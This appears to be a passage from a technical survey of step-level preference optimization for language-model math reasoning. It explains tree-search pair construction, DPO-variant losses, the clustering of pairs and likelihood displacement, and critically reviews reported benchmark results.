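The search goes back to the correct division. If the values stayed the same, it would first try the third option after 21 visits to the prefix. With a larger $c$, it would try that option sooner.

Next comes expansion. When the search reaches a node without children, the policy samples several possible next steps, and the search scores the new prefixes by

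$$R(s)=O(s)+C(s),\qquad r(s,a)=R(s')-R(s)$$

$O$ is 1 for a finished response with the right answer, −1 for one with a wrong answer and 0 for an unfinished response. $C$ is the model's own judgement of whether the partial solution is heading in the right direction. The prompt contains the partial solution and the options "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect", and $C$ is the probability that the model gives to A. The search then continues from the new step until the response ends.

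The last stage, backup, carries the result up the path to the prompt:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow\frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')},\qquad N(s)\leftarrow N(s)+1$$

$V(s)$ is the average value of the steps that follow $s$, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

If $\gamma=1$, the rewards along a finished path add up to $R$ at its end minus $R$ at its start, and the self-ratings in between cancel. Siblings have the same start, so their ranking depends only on the endings below them. A right ending scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so the answer check outweighs the model's self-rating, which mostly breaks ties.

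The tree search also changes what $Q$ measures. A Monte Carlo estimate from independent rollouts gives the chance of success when the policy completes the response. In the tree, visits concentrate on the better branches, so $V$ is weighted toward the value of the best continuation found so far. A step after which the policy usually fails can therefore get a high value if the search finds one good way to continue.

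The self-judgement also needed the known answer, which Xie and colleagues put in the evaluation prompt. They measured how often the model rated a correct solution above a wrong one. On MATH, it did so 76.6% of the time with the answer in the prompt and 48.1% without it, which is no better than guessing. Adding the self-judgement to the answer check raised the share of GSM8K problems that the search solved from 84.4% to 85.8%.

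### The pair at each depth

A tree of depth $T$ gives $T$ pairs, one per level. Several nodes at a level may have children, so Xie and colleagues pick the parent with the highest product of its own visit count and the range of its children's visit counts. That parent's child with the highest $Q$ becomes the chosen text, the one with the lowest $Q$ becomes the rejected text, and the rest go unused. Picking the extremes of several noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the difference between them. This bias matters more when each estimate is based on few visits, and this search ran only five iterations per step.

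To allow for wrong labels, Xie and colleagues soften them. Write $g$ for the gap $\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)$, so that the plain DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(g)-\alpha\log\sigma(-g),\qquad \alpha=\frac{N_l}{N_w+N_l}$$

where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the chosen and rejected steps. The second term is the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and $\alpha$ acts as the probability that the label is wrong. Plain DPO always rewards a larger gap. This loss has its minimum at $g=\log(N_w/N_l)$. For the baker's pair, with three visits to the correct division and one to the slip, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the target gap is 1.1.

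If both steps have the same number of visits, the target is zero and the model learns no preference from the pair. If the rejected step has more visits, the target is negative, and training favors the step with the lower value. This can happen when the policy gives a poor step a high probability, because the selection rule then keeps visiting it.

### What the search added

The starting model was Mistral-7B after supervised training on about 540,000 mathematics and coding problems. Xie and colleagues grew trees for problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, trained on the pairs, and used the updated policy to grow the next trees. They did the same with multiple-choice questions, including ARC-C (school science) and CSQA (everyday knowledge):

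| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Step pairs, all from the initial policy | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| Whole-response pairs, fresh each round | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| Step pairs, fresh each round | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| Same, with worked solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

The last row shows the headline results, gains of 5.9 points on GSM8K and 5.8 on MATH. In that run, the search also had access to the datasets' own solutions. This raised the accuracy of the training signal from 81.2% to 97.9%, but introduced text that the policy hadn't written.

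Without those solutions, and under a similar compute budget, step pairs beat whole-response pairs by 1.0 point on GSM8K and lost by 0.7 on MATH. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer step pairs from the tree for mathematics. The evidence for them is stronger on the multiple-choice tests, where they led by 11.7 points on CSQA, but the other margins were about one point. Training the model to answer directly, without any reasoning, did better on CSQA, at 79.3%.

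Fresh data made little difference in mathematics, adding 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. It added about six points on both ARC-C and CSQA. Xie and colleagues suggest that fixed data is enough when supervised training has already prepared the model well for the task. In the multiple-choice experiments, the fixed-data run used 19% of the training set and the fresh-data run used 48%, so part of the gap may come from the amount of data.

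There is also a theoretical argument for fresh data. Suppose training makes the policy more likely to write a bad step that the initial policy almost never wrote. A fixed dataset has no pair that rejects this step, so the loss can reach zero while the policy keeps writing it. Fresh sampling would produce the step, and a pair could then reject it. Xie and colleagues prove that fresh sampling eventually removes every bad response, assuming a finite set of responses and a loss that reaches exactly zero in every round. In real training, the loss doesn't reach exactly zero. Accuracy in their runs rose and fell in cycles, which they attribute to incomplete optimization. A mediocre response is rejected in favor of a good one in one round but can still be sampled, and when it is then preferred over a worse one in the next round, it becomes more likely again.

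Growing a tree took about two minutes per problem, so one full pass over 24,000 problems needed about 30 days on an A100, an Nvidia data-center chip. Performance usually leveled off after 30% of the data, or roughly ten days. Hwang and colleagues' search for first errors took only a small fraction of that time, 2.7 GPU hours, although the setups differ. On MATH, sampling several answers and taking the most common one brought accuracy above 35%, while the trained model stayed around 32%.

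### Training a value model as well

DPO does away with the separate model that estimates how promising a partial response is. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, put one back. They added a small output layer to the policy that predicts a value $V_\phi$ between −1 and 1 for any prefix. With $\Delta V=V_\phi(y_w)-V_\phi(y_l)$, their loss has three parts:

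$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(g)+\max(0,\,\delta-\Delta V)+\big(g-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta V]\big)^2$$

The first term is DPO. The second trains the value layer to score the chosen text at least $\delta$ above the rejected text, with $\delta=0.5$. The third pulls the policy's gap toward the value gap, and the stop-gradient operator sg prevents this term from changing the value layer. Its weight in training was only 0.001, so the pull is weak. If $\Delta V$ is 1 and nothing else affects the policy's gap, the third term balances the DPO term when that gap is just under 5. Chen and colleagues also kept a supervised loss on correct solutions, with a weight of 5.

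They tested the method on DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, which wrote solutions that could run Python code. OCWCourses has 272 university-level science and mathematics questions.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.7 | 56.9 | 27.5 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 28.3 |
| Full method | 81.7 | 59.5 | 34.2 |
| Full method without the third part | 80.2 | 58.3 | 32.1 |

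The lead over ordinary DPO is larger than in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but we can't credit all of it to branching. For each chosen step, Chen and colleagues took up to two rejected siblings, one "cousin" from the same depth with a different prefix, and one complete but wrong solution from another depth. Up to half of the pairs therefore didn't branch from the chosen step's own prefix. In a cousin pair, an unlucky earlier step can decide the label, as with openings G and H.

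Chen and colleagues included cousins because their test-time search compares prefixes that have diverged. The model extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the ones to which the value layer gives the highest values. Sibling pairs show which step is better from one prefix, but they don't put different prefixes on a common scale. With this search over three partial solutions, accuracy rose to 86.5% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MATH. When they trained on preferences alone, without the term that fits the value layer to the tree's actual values, the same search reached only 56.7% on MATH.

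### Plans and margins

*CPL* builds its trees from plan steps such as "find the number sold in May", and only the last step writes out the calculation. Plans are meant to carry over to other subjects better than formulas do. A separate value model scores unfinished plans during the search. *CPL* then pairs every sibling that has a positive value, as preferred, with every sibling that has a negative value, as dispreferred.

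The loss moves the difference in estimated value inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(g-[V(s_w)-V(s_l)]\big)$$

$V(s_w)$ and $V(s_l)$ are the tree's values after the chosen and rejected steps. Since both steps start from the same prefix, the difference between these values equals the difference in advantage. This difference acts as a margin, so the policy's gap has to be larger before the loss becomes small. It also changes each pair's gradient weight. At the start of training, when $g$ is zero, the weight is 0.50 for a pair with almost equal values and 0.67 for a pair whose values differ by 0.7, which is typical of the plan steps.

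The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the preference between two steps depends on their immediate rewards, whereas the search labels them by value, which includes everything that follows. The loss is easier to justify as DPO with a larger margin for more consequential decisions.

A comparison on the first round of tree data separates the effect of using steps from the effect of the margin. All three preference methods started from the same supervised model, a version of DeepSeekMath-Base:

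| Training | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 36.3 | 63.8 | 42.7 | 28.8 |
| DPO on whole responses | 37.7 | 69.3 | 43.9 | 24.2 |
| DPO on steps | 37.9 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 25.3 |
| DPO on steps with the margin | 40.6 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 31.3 |

Switching from whole responses to steps gained 0.2 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, about eight problems on each test. Adding the margin gained 2.7 points on MATH and 1.2 on GSM8K. The improvements on HumanEval and GPQA are larger in percentage terms but amount to about ten questions each, because the tests have only 164 and 198 questions. After a second round, the model reached 41.6% on MATH and 73.8% on GSM8K, up from 35.2% and 63.2% before this training.

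So plain step pairs again did about as well as whole-response pairs. Unlike a bare label, the tree's values seem to include useful information about how much the choice matters.

### Ranking the whole list

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) argue in *TPO* that picking pairs wastes most of a tree. They started with the problems that Lai and colleagues had collected, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote eight more solutions for each problem by continuing from intermediate steps of the correct one, making a list of ten. ChatGPT then scored each solution by comparing it with the correct one, rather than using rollouts.

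Their loss runs over every pair in the list in which response $i$ has a higher score $v$ than response $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{v_i>v_j}\lambda_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

$$\lambda_{ij}=\big|2^{v_i}-2^{v_j}\big|\,\big|d(\tau_i)-d(\tau_j)\big|,\qquad d(k)=\frac{1}{\log(1+k)}$$

Here $r_i=\beta\log\rho(y_i)$, and $\tau_i$ is the position of $y_i$ when the current policy ranks the list. The weight $\lambda$ comes from research on search engines, where a mistake at the top of the results matters most. For the same difference in scores, swapping first and second place counts about 31 times as much as swapping ninth and tenth.

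The second part of the method deals with responses that share most of their text. Shared opening steps add nothing to $r_i-r_j$, so only the later steps can create a margin, and those may also look alike. In one example, two solutions to a sum of complex numbers had nearly the same wording, but one mistakenly added before multiplying. A third solution was correct but worded differently. Similarly worded responses tend to gain and lose probability together, so the policy could rank the wrong solution above the correct one with unfamiliar wording.

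To counter this, Liao and colleagues match up the steps of the two responses and multiply each step's contribution to the margin by

$$1+\cos\big(e_k^i,\,e_k^j\big)$$

where $e_k^i$ is a numerical representation of the meaning of step $k$ in response $i$. Two steps with identical meaning get a weight of 2, and unrelated ones get 1. This amplifies a small but fatal difference between similar steps. It equally amplifies the difference between two correct paraphrases, from which there is nothing to learn.

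Qwen2-7B-Instruct averaged 45.2% on four mathematics tests before training, 50.9% after DPO with one pair per problem, and 54.4% after TPO. Removing the step weights lowered the score by 0.4 points. The effect is small but probably real, since Liao and colleagues repeated the training 20 times with and without the weights and found consistent differences.

Most of the remaining advantage came from using more of the list. Ordinary DPO reached 53.3% when trained on nine pairs per problem, matching the best response with each of the others, which recovered about two thirds of TPO's lead. With DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, the same change recovered about half. TPO also lowered the Qwen model's score on HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%, a bigger loss than DPO caused.

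### Pairs from one tree are not independent

Nine pairs from one problem carry less information than nine pairs from nine problems. Education researchers face the same difficulty when they assign whole classes to a teaching method, because students in a class resemble one another. The standard correction, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it, is the design effect:

$$DE=1+(m-1)\rho$$

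In this formula, $m$ is the number of observations per cluster, and $\rho$ (unrelated to the ratio in the DPO loss) is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of observations by $DE$ gives the effective sample size. Take 10,000 preference pairs and suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2:

| Problems | Pairs per problem | Design effect | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
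| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 1.6 | 6,250 |
| 500 | 20 | 4.8 | 2,083 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.8 | 481 |

However large the tree, one problem can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent pairs, or five in this case.

The formula applies directly when researchers use pairs as a test set. Chen and colleagues measured how often their models ranked pairs correctly, using 10,633 pairs from 400 questions, or about 27 per question. With the same $\rho$, those pairs give about as much information as 1,700 independent ones, so the true margin of error is about 2.5 times the one calculated from the raw count. For training, the design effect is only a rough guide, since a network learns more than a single average.

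Sharing a prefix removes one source of correlation, because the quality of the prefix cancels within each pair, but other sources remain. All the pairs from a problem depend on the same reference answer, and if it is wrong, the whole tree has bad labels. Backup also passes each result to every step above it, so one lucky ending raises the value of steps at several depths and can change which step is preferred in several pairs. Pairs from the same parent overlap even more. Five siblings make ten pairs but have only four independent differences in value, since the other six follow by subtraction.

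Teams training reward models on human rankings had to deal early on with pairs that share responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. If developers shuffle the pairs into the dataset, the model trains on each response at eight separate points in a single pass, which Lambert notes makes it overfit. Developers can avoid this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into one batch and averaging their losses, which also stops prompts with many responses from dominating. The same averaging would suit search trees, whose sizes vary a lot, but it can't add information that the pairs lack.

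### Many branches or many problems

In a teaching trial, the number of classes usually matters more than their size, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. The table above suggests that the number of trees likewise matters more than the number of pairs drawn from each. If new problems are freely available, the best design is to draw one pair from each problem.

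New problems do have a cost, though, because the model has to generate the prefix before it can branch. Suppose that starting a problem costs $c_0$ and each pair from it costs $c_1$. For a fixed budget, the effective number of pairs is greatest at

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If starting a problem takes four times the resources of adding a pair and $\rho$ is 0.2, four pairs per problem is best. With $\rho=0.05$, the best number is about nine. Moderate branching on many problems therefore works better than either extreme, unless pairs from the same tree are nearly independent.

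Finding a useful pair may also require several branches. If the policy takes a bad step 10% of the time, two siblings include at least one good and one bad step in 18% of cases, five siblings in 41% and ten in 65%. A team with plenty of problems can skip those where the siblings are all good or all bad. A team with a limited set of hard problems has to branch more widely or leave most of them unused. But extra siblings don't make the labels more accurate, which takes more rollouts per sibling from the same budget.

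The experiments only partly test this trade-off. In *CPL*, using all the plan pairs from each parent instead of one improved the results, but using all the pairs of final solutions made them worse. TPO's scores rose steadily as the lists grew longer. Both experiments added pairs without reducing the number of problems, so they show that a tree can hold more than one useful pair, but not that bigger trees are a better use of the budget. On multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues found that sampling four first steps and then two at each later node did better on five of seven tests than sampling three at every node, even though a full tree of depth three would have 16 endings instead of 27. Variety near the start seems to matter more than variety further down.

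Comparing siblings that are too alike adds little training signal, even if there are many of them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that reward models learned better from comparisons between responses to different prompts than from comparisons within a prompt. The advantage was greatest when the responses to a prompt were similar in quality. DPO can't use cross-prompt pairs directly, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt. But a developer can spread the branch points over more problems and skip branch points where every sibling has about the same value.

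## What the loss learns from branched pairs

Most of the methods above finish by running DPO on their branched pairs. In one idealized case, we can calculate exactly which policy this training produces.

### The ideal result

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, proved the main theorem. Suppose the reference model generates a prefix $p$ and then two alternative next steps, $a_1$ and $a_2$. We mark $a_1$ as chosen with probability

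$$\sigma\big(A(p,a_1)-A(p,a_2)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage as the reward. With unlimited pairs of this kind, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss also maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{A(p,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a\mid p)\Big]$$

The second objective, which Setlur and colleagues call advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, trains the policy without pairs. The policy learns to imitate steps sampled from the reference model, with more weight on steps that have a higher advantage.

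The proof shows that both objectives have the same solution:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid p)=\frac{1}{Z(p)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid p)\,e^{A(p,a)/\beta}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, with the prefix as the prompt, the next step as the response and the advantage as the reward. When labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward, minimizing the DPO loss recovers the policy that this formula gives for that reward. Training on the weighted objective maximizes, at each prefix, a sum of terms $w_a\log\pi(a\mid p)$, where $w_a=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid p)\,e^{A(p,a)/\beta}$. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the sum is largest when each probability is proportional to its weight $w_a$.

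The baker's third line is correct 75% of the time, with an advantage of +0.2, and wrong 25% of the time, with an advantage of −0.6. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy gets the line right 94% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, it gets the line wrong only about 0.01% of the time. Lines 1 and 2 stay the same, because every alternative the policy would generate there has the same advantage.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

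- The reference model generates the prefix and both next steps, and the loss covers only those steps.
- The advantages are exact and all refer to the same completing policy.
- The labels are random, with the probability given above.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the model can adjust its probabilities after each prefix without affecting any other prefix.

The theorem's condition on labels requires the worse step to be marked as chosen at least 27% of the time, because two step values can differ by at most 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73. Real methods always mark the step with the higher estimate as chosen. Without the random reversals, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the policy widens the gap between the two steps. A small advantage then pushes the policy in the same direction as a large one, which may be why *CPL* gained from adding a margin based on the difference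 in value.

A common way of making pairs does satisfy a Bradley–Terry model. Suppose we run one rollout from each of two steps, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, and keep the pair only if exactly one succeeds. The chance that the first step is the chosen one is

$$\frac{v_1(1-v_2)}{v_1(1-v_2)+v_2(1-v_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{v_1}{1-v_1}-\log\frac{v_2}{1-v_2}\right)$$

The reward is now the log odds of success. For the baker's third line, these labels favor the correct division 99% of the time, compared with 69% under the theorem's rule. So DPO on single steps labeled by single rollouts also has an exact optimum, but that optimum favors the better step more strongly.

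Even the ideal optimum is only one round of improvement, because the advantages are defined with the old policy completing the response, and training changes how the response continues. Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gain in accuracy. The bound grows when some steps have a large advantage, and shrinks when the estimates are too high or there are too few training problems.

### The eightfold result

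Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems modeled on GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on growing amounts of this synthetic data. Adding the trained model's own correct solutions helped about as much as doubling the data. Training on both these solutions and the model's wrong responses, cut off at a critical step, helped as much as using eight times the data.

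In the fitted curves for supervised training, the error rate is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the amount of data. Eight times as much data therefore removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

To find the critical steps, they sampled eight wrong responses to each question and estimated the value of every step under a "best-of-5" policy, which succeeds if any of five attempts does. If one attempt succeeds with probability $v$, this value is $1-(1-v)^5$. The baker's slip then has a value of 0.41 instead of 0.1, and the correct division has a value close to 1. They cut each response after the first step with the lowest value and used the shortened response as the rejected text.

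One reason for using best-of-5 was that estimates of success rates near 1 are less noisy. This helps with good steps, but it makes the estimates noisier for steps that usually fail. For the baker's slip, the variance of a single trial rises from 0.09 to 0.24, and each trial takes up to five rollouts.

The choice of pairs mattered a great deal. Randomly pairing correct and incorrect responses gave no improvement over supervised training, and tuning $\beta$ didn't fully prevent a decline. Pairing the responses whose wording differed most worked somewhat better, but not as well as cutting the incorrect response at a critical step.

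However, this experiment doesn't test the theorem exactly. The printed algorithm pairs the truncated wrong response with a complete correct solution, which need not share any of its steps. In the baker's problem, the rejected text would be "6 × 12 = 72 rolls", "72 − 40 = 32 rolls left" and "32 ÷ 4 = 9 bags", while the chosen text could be a separate solution written by GPT-4. The terms for the first two lines wouldn't cancel, so training would lower the probability of two correct lines along with the wrong one. The labels also aren't random, and the chosen and rejected texts differ in length.

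The eightfold result is therefore better evidence for truncating the rejected response than for holding the prefix constant. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that rejecting the pit alone worked better than rejecting everything after it.

Setlur and colleagues did sample pairs exactly as the theorem requires in a toy problem. The model is given a star-shaped graph and must write the path from the center to a given end point. Only the first node after the center is hard to predict, since the model can copy the rest from the input. Under supervised training, the model tends to memorize that node instead of learning how to find it. Branched DPO sharply reduced the test error when it started from an early supervised checkpoint, after 60 or 200 iterations. When it started after 580 iterations, it did no better than further supervised training. By then the model had memorized the training graphs,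 so it almost always predicted the hard node correctly, leaving few errors for the pairs to correct.

With real problems too, a model may succeed in training despite a bad habit, and rollouts on those training problems then give the habit a high value. One sampled solution, about a girl saving for a 100-dollar wallet, computed 100 × 2 = 200 for no reason and still reached the right answer. The estimates correctly gave that step a low advantage. If they had overestimated it, training would have made the step more common, which would have raised its estimated value further.

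A fuller version of the algorithm also cuts a correct response at a step with a low value and uses the shortened response as another rejected text. On MATH, this reduced the error at every amount of data tested.

### GPO's version

*GPO* proves nearly the same theorem by the same argument, but always measures advantages by having the reference model complete the response. Its procedure, like Setlur and colleagues', departs from the theorem. It runs four rollouts from each step of a response, finds the step with the highest advantage, and generates two continuations after it, one correct and one incorrect. The continuations share a prefix, but the loss covers everything up to the final answer, and the correct continuation is always preferred.

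The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and the two MMLU tests cover many academic subjects:

| Test | Questions | Before | DPO | GPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3,250 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,320 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 58.9 |
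| MMLU-Pro | 2,407 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 51.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 |

The AIME gains are two questions each, while the MMLU gain, though smaller in percentage points, is about 260 questions. The paper describes the scores as averages of three runs, but every MATH-500 and AIME score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, which would be unlikely for so many averages. It is therefore unclear how much the results vary between runs.

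The branched data also took 1.8 times as much computation to prepare, and the plain DPO baseline got no extra data to offset that difference. The best evidence that the branch point matters comes from a test that used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. On MATH-500, branching at the estimated critical step gave 87.9%, while branching at a random step gave 79.9%, about the same as no branching.

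It is less clear what makes a step critical. In a small study, 50 students chose the most critical of four steps in each of five failed solutions, and between 44% and 88% picked the step that *GPO* had found. In one solution, that step counts a stove as the fifth object when it is the seventh. *GPO* gave this step the highest advantage in the response, but a mistake like this should lower the chance of success and so have a negative advantage. Noise from using only four rollouts could explain the discrepancy.

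### What one-step training leaves out

The objection that training on a single step wastes the rest of the solution led Xu and colleagues to weight every step of two complete solutions in Full-Step-DPO. If $r_i$ is their process reward model's score for step $i$, between 0 and 1, the step's share of the gradient is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(chosen)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(rejected)}$$

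Training therefore pushes hardest toward the best-looking steps of the chosen solution and away from the worst-looking steps of the rejected one. With a very large $\gamma$, only one step on each side would count. This resembles Step-DPO, except that the two steps would usually follow different prefixes. Each cell below gives the GSM8K score followed by the MATH score:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
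|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 70.7 / 24.8 | 79.6 / 28.9 | 81.4 / 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 / 32.6 | 62.3 / 23.4 | 80.1 / 31.8 | 82.0 / 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 / 51.7 | 87.3 / 51.7 | 86.6 / 52.9 | 87.9 / 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 / 53.9 | 27.3 / 20.0 | 88.4 / 54.9 | 89.3 / 55.4 |

The DPO column is a poor baseline. Lai and colleagues found that ordinary DPO improved Qwen2-7B-SFT, and Lu and colleagues found that it improved MetaMath-Mistral-7B, so the collapses here must come from the particular pairs or settings.

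Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO in all eight comparisons. Its leads on MATH were only 0.3 and 0.5 points for the last two models, for which Xu and colleagues tested the versions that Lai's group had released. The leads were larger for the first two models, which Xu and colleagues trained themselves on the published Step-DPO pairs.

The gains also probably do not come mainly from identifying good and bad steps. The experiments used $\gamma=0.5$, so the heaviest step in a solution could count at most $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as much as the lightest. The reward model's training labels were crude too, since each step was labeled right or wrong according to whether the whole solution was correct. Changing $\gamma$ did affect accuracy, which was highest at intermediate values. But the weights on each side also add up to one, so a long solution no longer contributes more to the gradient than a short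 one, and this may account for part of the improvement over DPO.

Still, the objection has some merit, because Hwang and colleagues also found that the model learned more from a whole correct continuation than from its first step alone. That result supports using a longer chosen continuation, which can still branch from the shared prefix.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* raises a different problem. A late branch can't teach the model to choose a better strategy at the start. If a well-executed poor strategy beats a badly executed good one, the label also confuses choosing a strategy with carrying it out. The method therefore trains these two skills separately. For each of 450 problems, a model writes eight solutions, each prompted with a different strategy, such as working backward or checking as it goes. A judging model scores them from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency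 and coherence. The first phase pairs the best solution with each of the other seven, which amounts to branching at the prompt. The second phase mostly pairs an original solution with a repaired version that uses the same strategy.

On three difficult mathematics tests, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model averaged 48.3% before this training. Step-DPO raised the average to 50.4%, the two-phase method to 54.2%, and both together to 56.5%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if early and late comparisons teach different things. Each test had only 150 problems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

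The paper also proves a version of the advantage theorem for whole responses, replacing the advantage with the judge's score. In its pairs, the higher-scoring response is always the chosen one, which violates the assumption of random labels. Even so, the trained model's log-ratios rose almost linearly with the scores ($R^2=0.97$). The ideal formula can therefore describe training fairly well in practice, at least before the gaps grow too large.

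### When the chosen side becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen response loses probability, and this is more likely when the two responses are similar. Pal and colleagues described the problem in *Smaug* (2024) and analyzed pairs that differ in a single token. The problem matters particularly for branched pairs because siblings are often nearly identical.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that the probability of the chosen response can fall even when training uses one prompt and one-token responses. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as its reply to a statement. At the lowest point in training, the probability of "No" had dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of it had gone to "Yes".

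This happens because a model scores every possible next word by comparing the word's vector with the model's internal state, so changing that state affects all the words at once. For example, a single number might describe how strongly a word expresses disagreement: 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". A word's score is this number times the disagreement in the internal state. Training can raise "No" relative to "Never" by reducing the disagreement in the state. If the disagreement falls by 0.5, the score of "Never" drops by 0.75, "No" drops by 0.5, and "Yes" rises by 0.5. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes".

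Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. It can be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to other spellings, such as "yes". In a more worrying experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

For longer responses, they measure similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

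$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Pairs with higher scores contributed more to displacement. Removing them prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response.

Branching can make displacement worse or better, depending on where the pair ends. Siblings start from the same internal state and often stay close to it, which tends to raise the CHES score. The riskiest case is a pair that differs in one token and then repeats the same text. The later tokens of the chosen response should then become less likely, according to the one-token theorem described earlier. Ending both responses after the decision removes those tokens from the loss. Single-token pairs, like those used for phi-4, have no later tokens, but displacement can still occur, as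 the example of "No" and "Never" shows. CHES can't identify which single-token pairs are risky, because the score is always zero when both responses are one token predicted from the same state.

The probability of the chosen step should sometimes fall. At the ideal optimum, a step becomes more likely only if its advantage exceeds $\beta\log Z(p)$, so beating one bad sibling isn't enough. Suppose the baker's policy has a third option with a value of 0.6, and most of its other continuations have a value of 0.9. The policy should use the third option less often, even though that option beats the slip. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar rule for a single training update, in which a response becomes more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often.

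A developer can tell a useful fall in probability from a harmful one by sampling again from the branch points after training and seeing which steps gained the lost probability. This needs no new labels if a program can check the answers.

Another approach is to change the loss. Pal and colleagues add a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which weakens the push against text that resembles the chosen response. Unless the loss treats the prefix as part of the prompt, this leaves a term $(1-f)\,\beta\log\rho(p)$ with branched pairs, and training makes the prefix more likely whether or not it is good, a side effect like SimPO's.

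Researchers are still looking for a good general solution. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes how DPO measures distance from the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell in a small model trained on ordinary chat preferences.

### Processing the prefix once

The prefix-sharing method of Wang and Hegde makes branched pairs cheaper to train on. With a prefix of $p$ tokens and two continuations of $c$ tokens each, it cuts the number of tokens to process from $2(p+c)$ to $p+2c$. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the speedup is

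$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

The ratio of tokens processed without prefix sharing to tokens processed with it approaches 2 as the prefix becomes long relative to the two continuations. A 500-token prefix with two 30-token continuations would give a ratio of 1.89. Sharing also works with more continuations, so eight 100-token continuations of a 300-token prefix would take 1,100 tokens instead of 3,200.

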